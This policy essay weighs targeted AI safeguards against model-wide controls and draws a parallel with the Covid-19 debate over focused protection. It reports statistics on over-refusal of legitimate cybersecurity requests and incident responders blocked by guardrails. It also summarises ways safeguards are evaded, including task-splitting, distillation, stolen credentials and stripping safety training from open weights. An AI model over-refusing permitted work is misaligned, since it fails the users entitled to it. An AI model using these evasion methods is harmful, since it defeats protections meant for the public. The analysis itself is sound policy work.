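# Targeted AI risk controls and the difficulty of separating high-risk uses

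## What a targeted control is and what it needs in order to work

A targeted control on artificial intelligence restricts only the capabilities, users or uses that someone judges dangerous. AI companies and governments now rely on many such controls. The models that could help a criminal also do a great deal of ordinary work, and a rule that prevented the crime without restricting that work would have few drawbacks. To apply such a rule, though, someone has to be able to distinguish criminal uses from ordinary ones.

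A programmer who wants to fix the security flaws in a program and an attacker who wants to exploit them can both ask a model to find those flaws in exactly the same words. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced a scheme to give vetted security workers freer use of the company's models, gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to a patch or to an attack. Finding software flaws is a dual-use capability, meaning an ability that serves both legitimate and harmful ends.

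Context supplied by the user helps less than one might hope. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, found that three leading models refused one request but carried out another for identical actions because its opening lines were different. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 prompts from students defending live computer systems in a sanctioned contest. Language models from 2024 refused 12.2% of these legitimate requests, and they refused more often when the student mentioned having authorization (21.8% against 11.6%). Newer models may behave better, but an attacker can make the same claims as a defender, so it would be reasonable for a model to give such claims no weight. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, concludes that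 trustworthy context has to come from outside the conversation, for instance from an identity check or a professional certificate.

### Three ways to aim a restriction

A developer can target a control at specific capabilities. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for risky exchanges. They look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to give it some of the other's abilities. When the classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

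A developer can also target a control by user. On the same day, Anthropic gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. OpenAI has gone further and set up tiered access, with several levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request for a working exploit of a published flaw. The model refuses an ordinary user but gives a verified defender the code. If that defender then asks the model to run the exploit against a live target, it declines, because it does this only at the most permissive level.

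The remaining option is to target the use or the deployment, meaning what someone does with the system and where. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Overview*, approved customers may work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. The same person using the same model can therefore follow or break the rule depending on which system they work on. The European Union's AI Act similarly bases many of its duties on what a system is for.

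These categories overlap in practice. OpenAI's scheme uses all of them, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups vetted users and vetted use cases under "access restrictions", separately from measures that train a model to refuse or that suppress its capabilities.

A model-wide control, by contrast, restricts an AI model for all users and purposes. For example, a developer might decline to release or build a model. A control aimed at some users can become model-wide if the developer can't identify them. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone and did not restore public access to Fable 5 until July 1.

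### The misuse-use trade-off

Limits on what a model will do, or on who may have it, nearly always prevent some legitimate use along with the misuse. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. In their account, someone first acquires a capability, then the misuse causes harm, and then others respond. Restrictions at the first stage tend to be blunt because nobody yet knows what the output will be for. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a shorter version of their argument, gives the example of a hypothetical policy that bars a language model from producing any text about violence. It would stop some harmful content, but it would also stop the model from discussing many novels. A platform that takes down a faked image, or a court that punishes the person who made it, has far more information about how the output was used. Anderljung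 and Hazell therefore prefer to intervene at later stages where doing so works.

They think restrictions on capability are justified when some or all of three conditions hold: the harm is large, measures later in the chain are weak, or the restriction can be narrow. Later measures are weak against nuclear weapons, because defence is difficult and retaliation risks escalation, so states try to keep the weapons out of reach in the first place. To illustrate large harm, they describe two researchers who reversed a setting in a drug-discovery model so that it rewarded toxicity. Running on a 2015 laptop, the model listed over 40,000 toxins within hours, some of them predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX. A narrow restriction might track each user's behaviour over many outputs and reduce access only for people who keep producing suspicious material.

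Anderljung and Hazell also put the trade-off as a product of two ratios, which in slightly simplified form is:

(harm from misuse ÷ value of legitimate use) × (share of misuse stopped ÷ share of legitimate use lost)

They call the left-hand factor the Value Ratio and the right-hand factor the Targetedness Ratio. Their verbal definition inverts the Targetedness Ratio, but only the version in their formula, used here, fits the argument. Each share depends on how often the control catches that kind of request and how much it takes away when it does. The product of the two ratios is the harm prevented per unit of legitimate value lost, so a control prevents more harm than the value it removes when the product is above 1.

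A model-wide control is not targeted. Withdrawing a model ends all of its legitimate use along with all of its misuse, so the right-hand factor is exactly 1, and withdrawal is worthwhile only if the misuse does more harm than the legitimate use does good. This condition is hard to meet for a general-purpose model, although a small chance of an enormous harm could meet it.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) built 430 tasks around known software flaws and split each into steps, from explaining the flaw to demonstrating it to producing a working attack. Security experts judged which demonstrations came close enough to an attack to count as risky. Five of the seven closed models tested refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. If a refused request loses all its value, these models have Targetedness Ratios of about 3.6 to 1.6. For the refusals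 to break even, misuse would have to do harm worth 28% of the value of all the safe requests for the model that refused the fewest of them, and 62% for the model that refused the most.

There are two reasons to think that targeted controls disrupt legitimate use less in practice than benchmark results suggest. Anthropic's control hands flagged requests to an older model, so a user whose request is wrongly flagged still gets an answer and loses only part of the value. Cybersecurity is also a small part of what people do with these models, so a control can inconvenience a large share of security professionals and still affect under 5% of all sessions. Whether a restriction counts as narrow therefore depends a good deal on whether its effect is measured across all users or only among those in the affected field.

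### Four questions to ask of a targeted control

Two kinds of failure let a targeted control down. A sorting error places a person, request or use in the wrong risk group, in either direction. Leakage is harm or capability crossing the boundary between the groups after the sorting is over. Whether a control can work in spite of both comes down to four questions:

1. Can anyone identify the dangerous part?
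2. Does it stay separate from the rest?
3. How does harm grow with leakage?
4. What would the broader alternative cost?

Identification is never perfect. Irregular, a company that tests AI security, accepts in *Navigating Dual-Use* that any refusal policy will block some honest users and let some malicious ones through. With the same information, moving the boundary between allowed and blocked requests mostly trades one kind of error for the other. Anthropic sets its classifiers to catch many requests that it knows are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a "safety margin", and it made this buffer larger than ever for Fable 5. Two months after the launch, it cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

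People who block honest users by mistake may not find out how it affected those users. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was investigating a break-in by an autonomous AI system. Its staff tried to analyze the attacker's commands with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked them. Hugging Face complained in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that such guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff completed the analysis with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

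Risk can be hard to judge even when intent is not in question. In *CyberDualEval*, pairs of experts judged the same demonstrations using a shared rubric, without having to guess anyone's motives, and agreed on whether a demonstration was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. If specialists disagree on about one case in six, a classifier trained on their labels will inherit that inconsistency.

A targeted control can fail even when it sorts high-risk uses from others correctly. A thief who steals a verified defender's password gets the defender's access, which is presumably why OpenAI requires phishing-resistant login from customers with trusted access. A competitor may distil a restricted model and release the result without safeguards. Some attackers split a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent, as Wybitul describes, and combine the answers themselves. A capability that one company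 restricts may also be available elsewhere. The three open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested rarely refused anything and had the highest success rates on risky requests.

How much this matters depends on how harm grows with the number of successful misuses. Where harm is proportional to that number, as it roughly is with spam, a control that stops 95% of attempts prevents about 95% of the damage. Stopping the same share of cyberattacks may prevent much less. Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of attacks does a disproportionate share of the total harm, while the benefits to defenders are spread over many ordinary users. In the extreme case, one success is enough to cause the full harm. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the control, a hundred attempts have a better than 99% chance of at least one success, so the control does little more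 than delay the harm. The same problem applies to harms that reproduce themselves, because a single copied model file or infection can become many.

A control that lets some misuse through may still be the best one available, so it is important to ask what would be lost under the alternative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that blocking all cyber-related requests can hamper defenders. Anderljung and Hazell add that if developers keep frontier models from academics for fear of misuse, society becomes worse at understanding those models. But the losses from a broad control are easy to overstate. While Fable 5 was unavailable, Anthropic's customers could still use Opus 4.8, so they lost only the difference between the two models. The benefits are also easy to overstate. Anthropic found that several weaker models could spot the same flaws whose discovery by Fable 5 had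 alarmed the government, so withdrawing Fable 5 did not stop anyone from finding them with those models.

### Why Covid-19 is a useful test

Governments faced the same four questions on a very large scale during the pandemic. Their policies set apart people in danger, while AI controls set apart dangerous capabilities and users, but both need a boundary that somebody can draw and maintain.

Age looked like an unusually clear boundary between people at high and low risk from COVID-19. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022) estimated the pre-vaccine risk of death for infected people. It based its age pattern on 718 antibody surveys from 36 countries. The estimated risk was 0.0023% at age 7, 0.0573% at 30, about 1% at 60 and 20.3% at 90, an almost 9,000-fold increase from the youngest of these ages to the oldest. Age is also far easier to check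 than a hacker's intentions.

Governments tried to use the gap. The United Kingdom's shielding programme advised listed high-risk patients to stay at home and avoid contact. The Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020 proposed going much further, with "focused protection" for the vulnerable while everyone else lived normally and gained immunity by infection. Researchers could later compare infections and deaths among people on the shielding list with those among people not on it. Nobody has comparable figures for AI misuse, since successful attackers have good reason not to reveal which model they used.

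## The case for controlling only the dangerous part

### Focused protection

On October 4, 2020, three academics in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, signed a one-page statement against general lockdowns. They were Harvard biostatistician Martin Kulldorff, Oxford epidemiologist Sunetra Gupta, and Stanford physician and health economist Jay Bhattacharya. By October 7, almost 6,300 medical practitioners and public health scientists had also signed, according to Lenzer's news report *Covid-19* in the medical journal *The BMJ*.

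*The Great Barrington Declaration* (Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya, 2020) starts from the premise that the danger of dying from Covid-19 was more than a thousand times higher for the old and infirm than for the young. The 2022 estimates from antibody surveys support a figure that large if "the young" means children, but the risk for a 90-year-old was about 350 times that for a 30-year-old.

The argument also works when the gaps in risk are much smaller than these. On the same estimates, a 60-year-old is only about 17 times as likely to die as a 30-year-old. If everyone in a community of 800 people aged 30 and 200 aged 60 caught the virus, about 2.5 people would be expected to die, 2 of them aged 60. Perfect protection for the older group would prevent about 80% of the deaths while restricting 20% of the people, a Targetedness Ratio of about 4, compared with 1 for confining everyone.

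The Declaration also treated the protection as temporary. It said that every population eventually reaches herd immunity, defined as the point at which the rate of new infections is stable. As people at minimal risk became immune, the vulnerable would be less likely to meet someone infectious. A vaccine could speed this up, but the plan did not depend on one. Science-Based Medicine, a website whose writers strongly oppose the Declaration, reports that the Declaration's authors expected herd immunity in three to six months.

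Many critics objected to aiming for herd immunity at all. Bhattacharya replied, in an interview with *Reason* quoted in Hot Air's *What everyone is getting wrong about the Great Barrington Declaration* (2020), that locking down until a vaccine arrived was "also a herd immunity strategy", since a vaccine works by making the population immune. If he is right, the disagreement was over how people should become immune and who should bear the burdens in the meantime. The length of the wait for a vaccine also mattered. Bhattacharya told UnHerd in August 2021 that he had not expected one within nine months, or even twelve, and that its early arrival had not changed his view of lockdowns.

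The practical proposals targeted the places where the virus could pass from low-risk people to high-risk ones. Nursing homes would employ staff who already had immunity, test other staff and all visitors frequently, and rotate staff as little as possible. Retired people living at home would have groceries and other essentials delivered, and would meet relatives outdoors when they could. Everyone else would go back to normal at once, with schools, universities and restaurants open and young adults working in person. They would still wash their hands and stay home when sick. The protection was voluntary, so vulnerable people could also return to normal life if they wished.

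### Who pays for a general restriction

The Declaration also objected to lockdowns as unfair. It listed lower childhood vaccination rates, worse heart disease outcomes, fewer cancer screenings and deteriorating mental health, and said the working class and the young carried the heaviest burden. It called keeping students out of school "a grave injustice".

Bhattacharya expanded on this in *The Man Who Talked Back* (2023), a long Hoover Institution interview. He argued that lockdowns could protect only what he called the "laptop class", the minority who could work from home while other people served them. Everyone else had to go out to feed their families, so he thought the policy had no chance of working. He said lockdowns prevented close to zero Covid-19 deaths and did enormous harm, including 5.5 million years of life that American children could expect to lose because of the spring 2020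 closures, about 100 million people pushed into dire poverty worldwide, and 4.5 million Ugandan children who never returned to school.

These figures do not support the argument equally well. The estimate for American children is a projection from the link between schooling and lifespan, not a count of observed deaths. The poverty figure raises a harder problem, because a pandemic damages an economy even without government restrictions, as frightened people stay home and trade collapses. Only the damage that the restrictions themselves caused counts in favour of narrower ones. Supporters and opponents of the Declaration disagree mainly about how large that damage was and how many deaths lockdowns prevented.

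Bhattacharya has a medical degree and a doctorate in economics, and the Declaration reflects both. In ACTA's *Jay Bhattacharya Transcript* (2024), an interview with an American higher-education group, he described trade-offs as fundamental to nearly everything in medicine and public health. He told the Hoover Institution that the Declaration's approach was the standard policy for respiratory pandemics for a century, and the least original thing he had ever worked on. But Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that it was "scientifically weak, operationally impractical and ethically difficult".

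Bhattacharya conceded some ground on practicality two years after the Declaration. Science-Based Medicine quotes him as saying that "probably the most legitimate criticism" of it was the question of how to do focused protection. He said that a one-page document could not contain a detailed plan for every setting, and that it was meant as a change of principles and an invitation to local health officials to think creatively. As an example, he said that in a crowded city where several generations share a home, the health department could offer grandparents a hotel room for a few days if someone in the household had been exposed. He said this would have been difficult without a vaccine, especially in very crowded and very poor places, but possible. By his own account, people in those places were also the least able to comply with a lockdown.

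### An economic model of targeted lockdowns

Economists had reached a similar conclusion some months earlier by a different method. In *Optimal Targeted Lockdowns in a Multi-Group SIR Model*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2020) adapted the standard epidemic model, which sorts people into susceptible, infected and recovered (SIR) but otherwise treats them alike. They split adults into young, middle-aged and old groups with different rates of hospitalization and death, then looked for the lockdown policy that best balanced lives against lost output.

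They compared the best policy that treats all ages the same with the best policy that can treat them differently. With parameters for the United States and the economic loss held at 24.3% of GDP, the best uniform policy led to a mortality rate of 1.83%. Targeting by age cut this to 0.71%, or 2.7 million fewer deaths. A simpler targeted policy, with a strict rule for the oldest group and a looser rule for everybody else, achieved nearly all of the gain.

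Older people account for most of the deaths but relatively little of the economy's output, so a long, strict lockdown for them prevents many deaths with little economic loss. The planner can then be more lenient with the people who do most of the work.

This differs substantially from what the Declaration proposed. In the model, younger people still face a lighter lockdown and older people a long, strict one. The Declaration would have released the young immediately and offered the old help, leaving the choice to them. The economists also counted on a vaccine to end the epidemic. They found that targeting worked best when combined with testing, isolating infected people and reducing contact between age groups, so their results don't support relaxing everything else.

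The model assumes that the government can set a different rule for each age group and that people will at least mostly follow it. It also assumes that people who recover stay immune. Nobody in the model becomes more cautious on their own as deaths rise, which helps explain why the predicted death rates are so high. Contact between age groups follows a simple formula that does not account separately for care homes or shared houses. The 2.7 million figure is therefore best read as the number of lives that sorting by age could save if a government were able to enforce it.

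### Regulating what people do with AI

The closest equivalent in AI policy is use-based regulation, in which legal duties depend on what people do with an AI system, not on how capable it is. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued for this approach in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) posted on a blog. Howard wrote that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a web browser or a calculator, cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. Howard argued that if the law holds makers liable for misuse, only big companies with well-funded legal teams will be able to build such tools. Howard would instead regulate applications in fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

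The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies and so has a stake in the outcome, puts more weight on punishing wrongdoers. It argues that the law holds murderers liable whatever weapon they use, and that lawmakers do not write separate laws for making hammers. In its view, rules for model developers would burden small firms without changing whether criminals are liable for fraud they commit with AI.

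In Fortune (2026), supporters of what they call an AI Safety Management System make a newer argument, against rules that rely on testing a model before its release. They argue that to certify a model as safe, a regulator would have to anticipate every harmful task someone might give it, every tool it might use and every setting in which it might operate, and some of those tools will not exist when the model is tested. They would prefer regulators to evaluate AI systems continuously in real use, and to treat them much as the law already treats people who drive or practise medicine.

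The argument about testing seems to me the hardest of these to answer, because it holds even if the regulator is competent and the developer is honest.

The comparison with murder is more limited. Punishment works well enough when the police can find the offender and society can absorb the harm, as with most fraud. It works poorly against someone who releases a pathogen, and Anderljung and Hazell accept earlier restrictions for this kind of case. Howard's version works better here, because rules for hospitals or power grids apply before anything goes wrong. But such rules bind only people who operate openly in those fields.

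### Credentials and head starts

Some proposals keep the restriction inside the AI service but lift it for people who can show a good reason. Under Wybitul's scheme, experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories, each with its own check. In the biology example, anyone could ask about basic facts. Protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR would require proof of identity, which commercial services can check for under $2 per user. Questions about the surface proteins of viruses would require a biosafety certificate. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent, since it lists the precursors of controlled compounds as well as the compounds.

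Wybitul argues that where a model already refuses legitimate requests, a provider can ask for credentials only in those cases. This is a pure improvement if the checks keep out nearly all malicious users, because users who don't want to verify themselves are no worse off and the rest gain something. Where a model currently answers too much, new checks do burden users. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens, the upper limit for that field, would affect 0.85% of all queries. A virologist would face the check constantly, but only until completing it.

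Wybitul also acknowledges several drawbacks. The scheme ties real identities to sensitive questions, which creates a risk of surveillance. Researchers in countries without the right certificates could lose access. And some dangerous knowledge may not split into parts, because legitimate work needs every piece of it.

Differential access also aims to give defenders an advantage. Its supporters note that a restriction on everyone does not affect everyone equally. A foreign intelligence service can steal a model or build its own, and a criminal can use an open-weight model slightly behind the best, but a hospital's security team usually has no such alternative. Withholding a capability from all of them may therefore leave the hospital weaker relative to its attackers.

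The proposal has developers choose among three levels of openness according to how dangerous the capability is:

- For low-risk capabilities they promote access, with open release or financial incentives for defenders to adopt the tools.
- For medium-risk ones they manage access, with identity checks and priority for firms whose security work protects many others.
- For the most dangerous they deny access by default and admit only a few defenders.

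Even at the strictest level, some defenders benefit. For example, a government could keep a very capable system to itself and use it to run simulated attacks on other organizations to find their weaknesses. Access alone won't help organizations that lack the staff to use the tools, so the proposal includes outside security providers and support for adoption.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, apply the same principle to whole AI systems. Their lowest tier, for learning, contains deliberately limited models that anyone can download and use anonymously. The middle tier, for research and development, requires registration and has usage controls that tighten as capability rises. The top tier contains frontier systems, which only vetted organizations could use, with full records and no public weights.

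The proposed scheme scores each system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of its field, and a combined measure of its purpose and demonstrated safety. The highest of the four scores decides the tier, so a developer can't get a powerful model into the open tier by labelling it educational. Regulators or an independent standards body would run the scheme, not the developers.

Their main reason for closing the top tier is that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. A safety test of the original model therefore reveals little about modified copies.

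This scheme is broader than it first appears. Its top tier covers advanced reasoning, coding and autonomous agents, which includes models the public already uses, such as Claude Fable 5. Students and hobbyists would keep older or smaller systems but lose the best ones, even for harmless purposes. Toh and Jain accept that their approach concentrates capability in fewer hands, and hope a broad middle tier will limit the damage.

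### The reasoning they share

All of these proposals assume that risk is concentrated. Where a small share of people or requests accounts for most of the harm, a rule for that share can prevent most of it, and extending the rule to everyone else adds a large burden for little benefit. The evidence for concentration is much better for Covid-19, where researchers could measure deaths by age, than for AI, where it is mostly expert judgment about which topics and capabilities are dangerous.

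The proposals differ in how they treat people whom nobody has classified. Under the Declaration, these people live normally, so a vulnerable person whom the authorities overlook is exposed. Under Wybitul's scheme, the AI refuses to answer their sensitive questions, so an overlooked researcher loses some help. Overlooking a researcher usually does less harm and is easier to notice, since the researcher can complain.

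Supporters also make a political argument, that people tolerate a rule for longer if it rarely affects them, and that a broad rule tends to erode as the people it burdens evade it or lobby against it. Bhattacharya's account of workers who could not afford to stay home is an argument of this kind, as is Wybitul's expectation that companies would accept friction on 0.85% of queries. Anthropic's decision to cut its biology blocks within two months fits the pattern. But a narrow rule may also survive because the people it restricts are too few to resist it. For example, the strict lockdown for the old in the economists' model would have been easy for everyone else to support.

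Finally, neither the Declaration nor differential access needs its boundary to hold forever. The Declaration proposed protecting the vulnerable until enough other people were immune. Differential access is meant to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers get a similar model, and a repaired flaw stays repaired. The difference is that each stronger model may find flaws that the previous one missed, so defenders would need a new head start with every generation.

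## The case that the dangerous part cannot be separated

### The critics of focused protection

*Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic* (Alwan, Burgess and colleagues, 2020), a letter in *The Lancet*, rejected the central idea of the Great Barrington Declaration within two weeks of its signing. The letter became known as the John Snow Memorandum. Deepti Gurdasani of Queen Mary University of London coordinated it. Eighty researchers signed it, according to the university's press release, *Herd immunity in COVID-19 control is a dangerous fallacy*.

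The signatories denied that most people could safely catch the virus. Covid-19's infection fatality rate was several times that of seasonal flu, and some young, previously healthy people developed long Covid. *Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic* also pointed out that no one knew how long immunity lasted. If it faded within months, it would never be safe for vulnerable people to stop isolating. Alwan and colleagues added that vulnerable people made up as much as 30% of the population in some regions, and that experience in many countries had shown that governments could not confine an uncontrolled outbreak to one section of society.

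Long Covid changes who counts as low-risk. The Declaration relied on the fact that the risk of death rises steeply with age, but a 30-year-old who was very unlikely to die could still face months of illness.

Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, gave the official version of the argument in a written statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). He accepted the Declaration's premise that age was by some way the strongest risk factor, and he called focused protection "theoretically a perfectly attractive idea", but he objected that nobody could carry it out against this virus. In March 2020 senior clinicians had put about 17 million people, at least a quarter of the population, in the wider vulnerable group of those over 70 or with chronic conditions. People without symptoms could pass the virus on, so a carer or a grandchild could not know when to stay away. Government advisers who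 pooled 22 studies that summer estimated that about 28% of infections caused no symptoms, though the figure does not show how often people without symptoms infected others.

Whitty also thought the separation would have to last "year after year", with the loneliness that would bring. The Declaration's authors reportedly expected three to six months. Much of the disagreement over practicality comes from this difference, since many families could keep a grandparent apart for a season but very few could for several years.

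Whitty's estimate was longer because he doubted that infection would ever produce enough immunity. He wrote that populations never acquire full herd immunity to most of the major diseases he had worked on, such as malaria, HIV and Ebola. But the Declaration promised only a stable rate of new infections, not full immunity.

Later evidence in Whitty's statement partly supports both sides. SIREN, a large British study, found in early 2021 that people who had already had Covid-19 were over 80% less likely to catch it than people who had not. But reinfections rose from about 1.4% of confirmed cases up to mid-November 2021 to 10% in January 2022, after the Omicron variant arrived. Part of that rise must reflect the growing number of people who had already been infected. Even so, a country that had reached herd immunity through infection in 2020 would probably have needed another plan by the end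 of 2021.

Whitty concluded that if the government had tried focused protection before there was a vaccine, many vulnerable people would have caught the virus anyway and a significant proportion would have died. He thought this made the policy ethically very difficult, as did the head of the World Health Organization, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus. According to a study of press coverage, *Analyzing natural herd immunity media discourse*, Tedros called letting a poorly understood virus run free "simply unethical".

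Whitty helped to set up shielding and treated it as an addition to general measures. He argued that social distancing has an impact only if it applies to everyone or to a sizeable part of the population. The government may not always have seen things this way. *What the COVID-19 pandemic reveals about science, policy and society*, an article from October 2021, argues that the UK's initial strategy included letting immunity build up through infection while vulnerable people shielded. Whitty says that modellers had to take growing immunity into account, and that this is different from aiming for it.

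Khalife and VanGennep (2021), in *COVID-19 herd immunity in the absence of a vaccine*, agreed that gaps in protection make vulnerable people hard to shield, but rejected the assumption that everyone had to become immune in some way. They said dozens of countries were showing that containment was possible. This argument was less useful to a country like the UK, where the virus was already widespread.

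### What the Covid-19 Inquiry concluded

The Inquiry published its findings on political decision-making in November 2025. Its chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, did not mention focused protection in her statement on the *Module 2 Report*. She wrote that the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021 "undoubtedly saved lives", and that the four UK governments did not do enough to protect vulnerable people from either the virus or the response to it. Supporters of the Declaration can cite this second finding as evidence that better protection was possible, while critics can cite it as evidence that governments fail at protection even when they try.

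Hallett was more definite about dividing the country by place. She judged that England's tier system, which set stricter rules for areas with more infection, was unlikely to work, and that local restrictions in Wales had failed. Scotland's government responded quickly to outbreaks with strict local measures, and cases grew slowly enough to avoid a nationwide lockdown that autumn. The Inquiry therefore found a targeted control that worked for a time, but the more transmissible Alpha variant brought a wave to all four nations soon afterwards. Separating people by place may be easier than separating them by vulnerability, because people in one town mostly meet each other, while frail people depend on carers and relatives outside the protected group.

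Hallett said the Inquiry did not advocate national lockdowns. She thought the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary if the governments had brought in the milder restrictions of March 16, 2020 earlier. So her preferred alternative to a lockdown was a lighter restriction on everyone, imposed sooner.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in its full report *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, asks that future plans identify people who are likely both to be vulnerable to a virus and to suffer most from the restrictions, such as people in care homes. Separation can itself do harm, and the report quotes a March 2020 note by Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's adviser: "proper social isolation for vulnerable groups will kill many of them".

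Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, complain that the Inquiry reached its conclusions too easily, taking premises at face value and giving too little thought to alternative explanations. Ministers had at least heard the minority view. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, met Carl Heneghan and other "dissenting scientists" on September 20, 2020, two weeks before the Declaration.

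Sunetra Gupta, who co-wrote and signed the Declaration, also told the Inquiry that she remained critical of national lockdowns, in the *Witness Statement of Professor Sunetra Gupta* (2023). At a later debate in Oxford, which Honigsbaum describes in *Lockdown Redux*, she would not accept that the first lockdown had come a week too late. Some in the audience cheered speakers who condemned the damage lockdowns and school closures had done to young people's mental health.

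Hallett said that locking down a week earlier would have cut first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. The economist David Paton disputed these figures in UnHerd (2025). He cited a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid-19 deaths by just over 3% on average, and argued that infections in England were already falling before each national lockdown. The two percentages measure different things, but they are hard to reconcile. Paton also pointed to Sweden, which never locked down and had one of the lowest rates of excess deaths in western Europe.

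Paton does not discuss focused protection, and his evidence supports it only indirectly. If lockdowns saved few lives, a failed attempt at focused protection would have led to few more deaths than a lockdown. But Sweden relied on voluntary measures across the whole population, while the Declaration called for low-risk people to return to normal life immediately. Sweden's record is better evidence that people will be careful without a legal order than that a country can separate its vulnerable people from everyone else.

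### The same argument about AI

A developer normally trains one general-purpose model, and many of the skills that make it a good programmer also make it good at finding software flaws to attack. These skills share a single set of parameters, whereas a state can put a power reactor and a weapons plant on different sites and inspect each. The developer can train the model to refuse some requests or place a filter in front of it, but sceptics argue that the ability remains available to anyone who gets past these safeguards.

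Nobody has a full list of the dangerous skills. The journalist Derek Thompson argues that AI's risks are emergent, meaning that they appear unplanned as models improve, and that even the developers do not know what they will be. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan report this view in order to dispute it in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that appeared by May 2026. If Thompson is right, a control aimed at known dangers will miss some of the new ones in each generation of models.

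Users can also hide a harmful task by splitting it into innocent-looking parts. A filter strict enough to block the parts would also block students and engineers who ask about them for ordinary reasons. A company can review a customer's whole history instead, but this works only if the customer keeps to one account with one company. Knowing how to divide the task takes some skill, so this is more of a problem with experts than with the novices who would gain most from a model's help.

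Even if dangerous uses could be perfectly separated from safe ones, AI capabilities would still spread. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the core techniques for building AI systems are well known, that rivals can match the best models within months, and that open-weight models and widespread paid access keep the public only a few months behind the frontier. They contrast this with nuclear weapons, which depend on enriched uranium, a material that is hard to get or replace.

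Among people who accept most of this argument, some would control the most capable models as a whole, while others would rely much less on restricting AI and instead make its possible targets harder to damage.

### Controlling the whole model

A government that gives up on separating dangerous uses from safe ones can require a licence before a company releases a model, order the company to withhold it, or forbid the training of more capable models. Withholding a model does not address dangers that arise inside the company, which can still use the model internally. A halt to training does address them, but it would also forgo everything useful that the next models would have done.

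Thompson favours restrictions on what companies can release, arguing that AI is an "abnormal" technology and that a government which believes this must be willing to stop companies selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan complain, with some justification, that Thompson does not say what the restrictions would be.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called for an international halt to advanced AI development in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, published a statement asking for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it.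 The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement.

These campaigners mainly fear that developers will lose control of such a system. If they are right, sorting users into trusted and untrusted groups would not help much, because the danger would come from the model itself.

Supporters of model-wide control accept that it is worthwhile only if a model's expected harm exceeds its expected benefit, but they think the most capable models meet this condition because the worst outcomes are so bad. They also argue that the decision whether to control a model has to come before anyone has seen the harm, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

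### Strengthening the targets

Narayanan and Kapoor reach the other conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. In their 2026 essay, they define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

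The Austin ML Journal Club's summary, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), lists the original essay's measures under four headings. Some protect democratic institutions and civil society, some build the technical and political capacity needed for defence, some would help however AI develops, and some assume that people remain in control of it.

Their main example is computer security. The internet allowed new kinds of attack, such as self-spreading worms that caused billions of dollars in damage. Software makers responded by paying people who reported flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, testing programs automatically and getting better at distributing fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools, which anyone can download, have for years been better than people at finding some kinds of flaw. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly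 because defenders have fuller access to the systems they are testing.

To defend against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on the materials, specialized equipment and practical skill an attacker needs besides information. Governments can screen orders for synthetic biology products, track access to dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in these defences. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, and however the attacker obtained the model.

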